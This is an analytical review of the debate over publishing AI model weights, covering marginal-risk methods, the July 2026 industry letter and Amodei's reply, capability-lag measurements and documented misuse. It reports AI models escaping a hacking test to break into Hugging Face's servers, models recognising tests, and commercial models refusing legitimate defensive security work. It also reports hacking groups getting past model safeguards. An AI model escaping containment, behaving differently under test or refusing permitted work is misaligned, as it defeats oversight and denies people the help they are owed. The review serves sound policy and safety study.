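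He did accept one safety argument for openness. Developers get constant objective feedback about what their systems can do but much less about whether they are safe, so they deceive themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Developers can get some of this benefit without publishing code, by sharing their safety methods, plans and goals. His overall judgement was tentative, but he thought losing the option to slow down weighed heavily against openness late in the race.

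A developer could try to gain the benefits of openness and avoid its risks by publishing early work and stopping once the work becomes dangerous. Bostrom objected that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

Unlike the algorithms he had in mind, weights give a rival a finished system to use and adapt, but not the method for building a better one. Publishing an older model therefore probably erodes a leader's advantage less than publishing its newest research would.

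### Why publication may help attackers more in AI than in software

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from the debate over disclosing software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the two cases are comparable. Their "offence-defence balance" is how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with how much it helps defenders.

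Software flaws are a favourable case for publication. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves anyway. Other fields lack some or all of these conditions:

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A software flaw | Patch it and send the patch to every user |
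| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, published in 2003 | Replace the locking system by hand, one building at a time |
| How to make a virus that nobody can vaccinate against | Very little |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost nothing, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a shelter |

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the cases that are harder to defend against, because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems against a published detector until it no longer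 catches them.

Among attackers, publication most helps those with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. A state with excellent researchers can do the work itself, and a petty criminal may be unable to use the result. Published weights make this group larger, because they help anyone who could run a model but could not pay to train one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the cost of the computing that Meta used to train the Llama 2 models at about $6 million. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

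Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They counted only effects on security and left out the gains to science and the economy, which they thought could outweigh the harm. Their argument is weaker for AI systems that break into computers, a kind of misuse that has become prominent since 2020, because these systems exploit software flaws that people can patch. Anderson's result that open code helps attackers and defenders equally may then apply, though slow patching upsets that balance in practice.

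### Marginal risk in six steps

Critics of OpenAI's caution often said that a bad actor could get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and their 23 co-authors built on this objection a method that measures the marginal risk of a release, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. A language model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia contains the same facts. Several co-authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

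Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps and applied them to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Turning photographs of real people into sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have tools such as Metasploit | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
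| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real victims, and far less skill needed than with Photoshop |
| 5. Judge how easily new defences could cope | Defenders can search for flaws with the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
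| 6. State assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the tools and use them | Earlier models stay in use whatever safeguards later ones have |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) judged the marginal risk of publishing weights to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual images. Its method is useful because it separates harms that people usually discuss together. It also does not assume that closed models are safe, since its fourth step can compare an open release with a closed model whose safeguards also fail.

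They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said the gaps did not make these studies wrong, but left them insufficient to show an increased risk. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, written by one of the co-authors, summed up the paper as showing that there was not enough evidence to characterise the marginal risk. That summary is accurate, but the lack of evidence is as much a reason for more research as for releasing models. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn against treating the absence so far of any widespread catastrophe from open-weight models as evidence of safety. This goes slightly too far, because the absence is some evidence about the safety of models already published, though it is little evidence about more capable ones.

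Step 6 has also proved important. The low rating for software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. OpenAI had not published those models' weights, so the attack is not evidence about open release itself. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, so the 2024 rating is a poor guide to the risk in 2027.

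Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their six steps do not include weighing the benefits of a release against its risks, and cannot catch a danger that nobody has thought of. Two years later Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. They added that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because other people may later retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

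### How small increases compound

A developer that measures only marginal risk can always defend a release by comparing it with the model released before it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this danger a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing.

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 in 1,000, and ten successive open-weight releases each raise that chance by 5%. Suppose also that a rule forbids any release that raises that chance by more than 10%.

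| Release | Increase over the situation just before it | Increase over the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

Ten increases of 5% raise the risk by about 63% rather than 50% because each applies to a risk that has already grown (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). All ten releases pass if each developer compares its model with the risk just before its release, but the second release already fails if developers must compare with the original risk.

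The online forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers can get around a limit on each step by taking smaller steps. It also points out that small increases from many developers add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

The example depends on each release adding something new. Ten equally capable models add little more risk than one, since an attacker needs only one, so the risk depends more on the best available model than on the number of models. Defences may also improve between releases. A 63% increase in a 1 in 1,000 chance still leaves it below 2 in 1,000. That increase matters a great deal if the attack would kill millions, but much less if it would empty some bank accounts.

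The choice of baseline is still a problem, because companies do not all choose the same one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a world that has only, say, the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent in saying which baseline they use. A similar review of company policies, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warns that companies may wrongly conclude that they can weaken their safeguards without increasing harm once a rival has done so. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a model, whatever rivals do. A single company that lowers its standards could also lead many others to do the same.

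Both baselines are needed. A developer that withholds a model because AI in general has become riskier since 2023 prevents nothing if people can already download an equivalent, so the post-AI baseline is right for that decision. A government needs the pre-AI baseline to see how far total risk has risen. Shevlane and Dafoe had already suggested how a single developer could take total risk into account. They rejected the excuse that a publication makes only an incremental contribution, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and wanted researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

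### The July 2026 letter and the interests behind it

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI signed within days, and the number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks, according to *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute.

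Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reported that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed by 27 July. Constantin noted that the company had argued the same case in June, when Washington pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, criticised Anthropic's absence, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

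He also agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. Both sides want targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. Anthropic proposes stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

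Each side would profit from its own policy. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run open models, so free models increase its sales. Amodei's first measure would also end Nvidia's remaining trade with China. The American government lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved buyers there with a 25% surcharge, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Palantir has a partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for American government agencies. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the letter, describes the signatories in *AI #179 Part 2* as businesses trying to make the products that accompany their own as cheap as possible. He quotes a post by Julian Schrittwieser, joking that he could not wait for Microsoft to open-source Windows.

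*Cui Bono* observes that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's business just as closely. Limits on chips and distillation protect closed laboratories' investment in training. Mandatory tests could also favour them, because anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which may make it harder for an open model to pass. However, Amodei opposes the ban on Chinese models, saying it would shield American AI companies from competition. A company that cared only about its revenue might have kept quiet about the ban, though the motives on either side don't show who is right.

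### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Microsoft and the other signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability. If the weights are public, many teams can look for vulnerabilities in the models and build safeguards. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best recent evidence for the signatories' position. The company asked a commercial model for help responding to the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as The Indian Express reported. Security researchers had already complained that Anthropic's latest models refuse legitimate defensive work. The developer of a closed model has to guess from a request whether the user is attacking or defending.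 Kapoor and colleagues had warned that this is hard, because a search for software flaws looks much the same in both cases.

The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but not that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, since an attacker could also have downloaded GLM 5.2. A closed provider could remove the obstacle by giving verified security teams a less restricted model, which is close to Swire's category of telling defenders selectively. That would work better for a well-known company like Hugging Face than for a volunteer who maintains a small program and cannot prove her identity.

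The argument that open models will be safer because many outsiders can examine them comes from open-source software, and it only partly applies to models. Outsiders do find flaws in models, and having the weights lets them run tests that a closed service does not permit. But a published fix does not reach everyone who has the flawed version, and nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. Thezvi argues that researchers can get full access to a model's internals without the developer posting the weights online, though he concedes that this risks a leak like LLaMA's.

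### Does biology favour the attacker?

The letter discusses cybersecurity but does not mention biological weapons. Amodei uses biology as his main example of a field where broad access could favour attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried the Covid-19 vaccines into production.

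This is the same concern as Bostrom's cheap microorganism, applied to a particular kind of model. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning applies most strongly here, because a company under cyberattack can sometimes patch its systems within a day, while defenders cannot send a vaccine over the internet.

The best reply disputes the first half of the comparison by pointing out that somebody still has to do laboratory work to turn instructions into a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2024 that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to information compared with the internet. Those models were much weaker than today's. Amodei's phrase "widely available materials" also implies that obtaining materials would not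 delay an attacker.

So the disagreement is partly about how much a model can replace practical skill. A government can control biological weapons much as it controls printed guns, by regulating what people need besides the file, but only if the skill remains scarce and a model cannot coach a beginner through the laboratory work.

### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. People who worry about AI's dangers often share this fear. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values.

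Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. His proposals do little for somebody who distrusts Anthropic as much as the Chinese government, because an American company would still be one of the few holding a comparable system.

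Open weights reduce some kinds of concentration but not others. Kapoor and colleagues argue that they let more people decide what a model may say, since a closed developer sets the limits for everyone. They also argue that open weights increase competition among companies that build products on models. They doubt that open models will do much about the market for computing hardware, which a few companies already dominate. Nvidia, one of the letter's main sponsors, is the best known of these companies.

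Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models protect society against a monoculture, in which a flaw in one widely used system affects everybody at once. Their example is Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors that most computers use. Open models might reduce the problem because people adapt them in different ways. Bostrom feared that everyone would instead build on the same published design. Either could happen, depending on how many different models people start from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports Bostrom on one point, saying that developers who build on open weights inherit their flaws. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

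Thezvi argues that if anyone can download a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments will not accept the danger and may respond with surveillance of everyone who could run it. On this view, withholding one dangerous model would have left people freer. The argument assumes that open models will become that dangerous. It would also excuse a lot of secrecy if officials could invoke it before anyone had shown the danger.

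### Irreversibility and tests before release

Neither side disputes that publishing weights is permanent. The signatories acknowledge that the original developer loses control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, and they object only to prohibition as the response.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, fix it for all its users at once, and watch for misuse. According to a reporter's summary that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman said in Washington that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could deactivate a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined ones can find another copy.

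Closed weights can also be leaked or stolen. The same report found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights by December 2025, though leaks such as LLaMA's had happened. According to the report, AI developers' data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thieves would get a more capable model than the best open one and would have no reputation to protect.

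Permanence also has benefits. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that used them.

A developer that waits can publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. This favours waiting whenever a delay is likely to reveal something important. By itself, the argument would justify withholding every model indefinitely, a weakness it shares with the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about gun files. It therefore needs a way to decide when a developer has waited long enough.

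Amodei proposes testing capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, where alignment means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from small companies and universities, and would use the tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is the most important practical difference between them, because a government can wait for a demonstrated harm before ordering the developer of a closed model to fix it, but an open-weight model's weights are already public by then.

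Because open release cannot be reversed, it also affects what the tests have to cover. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release therefore matters more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for the worst case, including what happens when somebody deliberately retrains a model to do harm. A test of the model as published is too easy, because an attacker will not use it in that form. Tse and colleagues add that testing is harder because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

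Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails testing. A government that blocked its release would be banning that model, but not the whole category. He concedes that testing would have to be global and would need China's cooperation. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without that cooperation, an American rule would hold back American weights while a comparable Chinese model stayed available. Another forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, makes the same criticism of defences that Amodei proposed in an essay, arguing that nearly all of them assume bad actors do not have the weights.

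### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Dispute | Evidence that could help settle it | What would still depend on values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether open weights help defenders more | How attacks and patching change after a capable open release | How much harm to slow patchers is acceptable |
| Whether biology favours attackers | Trials of whether beginners do better laboratory work with a model's help | How much proof to demand before restricting something that could kill millions |
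| Whether small increases matter | Repeated tests against a fixed baseline | How large a total increase to accept |
| Whether open weights spread power | Prices, market shares and who actually runs the models | Whether to fear a few strong companies more than many weak attackers |
| Whether to publish when unsure | How quickly tests reveal new dangers | Who has to prove the case, the developer or the person objecting |

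Most of the disagreement between Amodei and the signatories over defenders belongs in the middle column, and he says pre-release testing should settle it. Testing would not settle their disagreement over concentration, because the two sides fear different people.

Bostrom identified another difference in values, which people in the public dispute rarely mention. It could lead two people to disagree about whether to publish even if they agreed about every probability in the debate. Almost 1% of the people alive die every year, so someone who cares mainly about the present population has a strong reason to want advanced AI sooner, for the cures and wealth it might bring, and to favour any kind of openness that speeds it up. Someone who gives future generations equal weight loses little by waiting and should care most about avoiding a disaster that would deprive those generations of a future.

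## Evidence on what published weights change, 2024 to 2026

Both sides of the July 2026 dispute wanted capable models tested, but they disagreed about what to do with the results. By then researchers had fairly good measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and a few experiments on whether models help people do dangerous things. There is less evidence of what attackers and defenders have done with open weights, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection or models.

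### How far open models trail closed ones

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, defenders have six months to prepare before anyone can download a model with that ability.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks AI progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. On average, that date was four months earlier.

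The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the data. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher than the older model's, the lag grew to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

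Epoch had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models were not catching up on this measure. Epoch thinks the new estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a narrower test, in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

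CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it included private tests. In April 2026 it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 97% on a mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

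CAISI works for a government that competes with China in AI, which is a reason to check its method. It committed itself to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it was running the model properly. It then combined the scores with a technique from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

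p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. A lag of eight months can leave a large difference on tasks that are hard for the open model.

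### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that the best recent open models are about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

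AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest were meant for people with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it could not break through the next defence or because it lost track of a long plan.

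| Who measured | What they tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some private | About 8 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026. An early test came that July, when the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against step 11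 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real network might be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

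These comparisons probably overstate the gap that an attacker faces. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore be choosing between a stronger model that refuses some requests and a weaker one that refuses few.

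Price affects the choice too. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was the weakest model on that test. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 $12.50. These are list prices, and the real cost of running open weights varies. Low prices help volunteers who check their own programs as much as criminals who attack them.

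### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. It tested the model as published and versions that its own staff had tried to make as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

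According to that thesis, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI itself was more reassuring. It said that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. It also reported that even the deliberately strengthened versions did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level.

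OpenAI went further than most developers by testing for deliberate misuse, but it was judging its own product. Its comparison with other open models also depended on when it ran the tests. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had not published their models a few weeks or months earlier, the same scores would have looked like a larger increase in marginal risk. When several models score close to human experts, a test of written answers cannot show which would help a beginner most in a real laboratory.

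Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, it could not withdraw the model the way it had withdrawn a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

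Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, as CAISI noted when it assessed GLM-5.2. Some researchers have therefore looked for protection that does not depend on the model refusing requests. They filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Filtering training data has worked in biology, at least for small models. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the paper on open technical problems, led a 2025 experiment that trained models from the beginning on filtered text. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and teaching them that knowledge afterwards was much harder than undoing earlier kinds of protection. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities and took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. However, the models could still reason about and use dangerous information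 if somebody supplied it.

The main counterexample comes from OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, where Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the implementation matter, but the two results are hard to compare because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better for removing a whole field of science than for removing narrow topics or changing habits such as rudeness and refusing harmful requests.

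Suppose a training set has a billion documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones leaves 100 behind. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, the model loses about 10 million of them, and many of those will be biology papers useful to a doctor using the model. A stricter filter would catch more dangerous documents but also remove more harmless ones. O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents.

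Several questions remain open:

- Nobody knows how thorough a filter must be for the largest models. If they learn more from each document, the 100 that slip through may be enough.
- Text on the internet comes in hundreds of languages, and a filter that works in English may miss the same material in another.
- Models can sometimes piece together a fact from many documents that each look harmless. Researchers cannot yet predict when that will happen.
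- A developer may discover only at the end of a long and expensive training run that the filter failed.

Hacking knowledge is harder still to filter out of training data, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a filter can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write that some Chinese developers had begun reducing the hacking ability of their new models by late 2026. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who considers removing hacking material from training cost-effective but "not perfect".

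### A trial with laboratory beginners

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial of what beginners could do with language models' answers, which benchmarks don't measure. The trial, published in early 2026, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus.

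The models made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether somebody completed the core series of tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the series, against five (6.6%) in the group without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

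Active Site also pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from slightly reducing a beginner's chance of success to more than doubling it. The result rules out a very large improvement, but only for those models, those participants and tasks of this kind.

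The trial supports the argument that practical skill still limits biological misuse, and it is a reason not to treat near-expert test scores as evidence of near-expert help. But the participants used the leading commercial models of mid-2025. CAISI estimates that the best open-weight model of April 2026 was about level with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the trial is a rough guide to what somebody could have downloaded that spring and a poorer guide to later models. Somebody planning an attack might also work for much longer than the one summer the trial covered.

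### Documented misuse

The clearest harm from open weights is their use in making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block these requests and report the users. In this case, publishing weights plausibly changed what offenders could do, although they already had other ways to make such images.

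For hacking, much of the public evidence comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) reports that an espionage group used a system called ARTEX, together with DeepSeek and another commercial language model, to attack several high-value targets. CrowdStrike calls the group VAPOR PANDA, using "Panda" for groups that it links to China. According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike researchers also said that month that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson do not name the hackers, so this may or may not be the same campaign.

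CrowdStrike also described four other groups, active between May and August 2026. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says they mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are closed, along with versions of DeepSeek. All four got past the models' safeguards. The Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups had less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

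Closed models were therefore at least as useful to these hackers as open ones. If DeepSeek had never published its weights, the four groups could probably have continued with Claude alone, at least until Anthropic noticed them and closed their accounts, which a provider cannot do to people who run the model themselves.

Reports that hackers "used DeepSeek" also leave unclear whether the hackers needed the published weights. DeepSeek both publishes its weights and sells access to the models on its own servers. Hackers who used that service could have done the same with a closed model from an equally tolerant company. Only those who ran the weights on their own machines, or rented them from another company, depended on their publication.

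Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports researchers' finding that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine tasks to AI and using it to write advanced malware. This before-and-after comparison doesn't include similar groups that didn't use AI. The state-affiliated groups might have increased their attacks anyway, for political reasons or because they had hired more people.

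Security companies also see an unrepresentative sample. CrowdStrike could examine the four groups' AI systems because the groups had left them exposed on the open internet. More careful hackers may use open weights more, because nobody else sees their requests, or they may prefer the stronger closed models. CrowdStrike sells defences against such attacks and gains customers when they look alarming, though inventing attacks could damage its reputation.

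The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with evidence about AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images. These harms do occur, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Research, defence and business

Some of the best evidence that open weights help research comes from government tests of Chinese models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers under its own control, so it could choose its own settings and did not have to send private test questions to DeepSeek. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public, and Moonshot's hosting limited them to some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall ability rested on a single benchmark and was less certain than those for the other models.

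AISI says its model transparency team needs access to weights for some of its research. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available. Tse and colleagues add that poorer research groups can build on a published model, and that outsiders can check a developer's claims about it. Zhipu AI, which helped write their framework, has an interest in the argument because it publishes open-weight models.

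Evidence about defence consists mainly of individual cases. The best known is Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after a commercial model refused to help it respond to an attack. According to Ding and Anderson, Zhipu AI also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Those organisations benefited because Zhipu waited before releasing the weights, so the case supports staged release as much as openness.

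Companies also use open weights to save money. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. But CAISI's comparison suggests that open-weight models are not always cheaper than small closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

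Wider figures are scarce. In a November 2025 study, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Open models handled only about a fifth of the traffic, although they cost far less than closed models and performed nearly as well on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was cheaper and at least as good. The estimate assumes that benchmarks measure what customers want, which CAISI's private tests give some reason to doubt. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that run the weights themselves, the users who most need the weights to be public.

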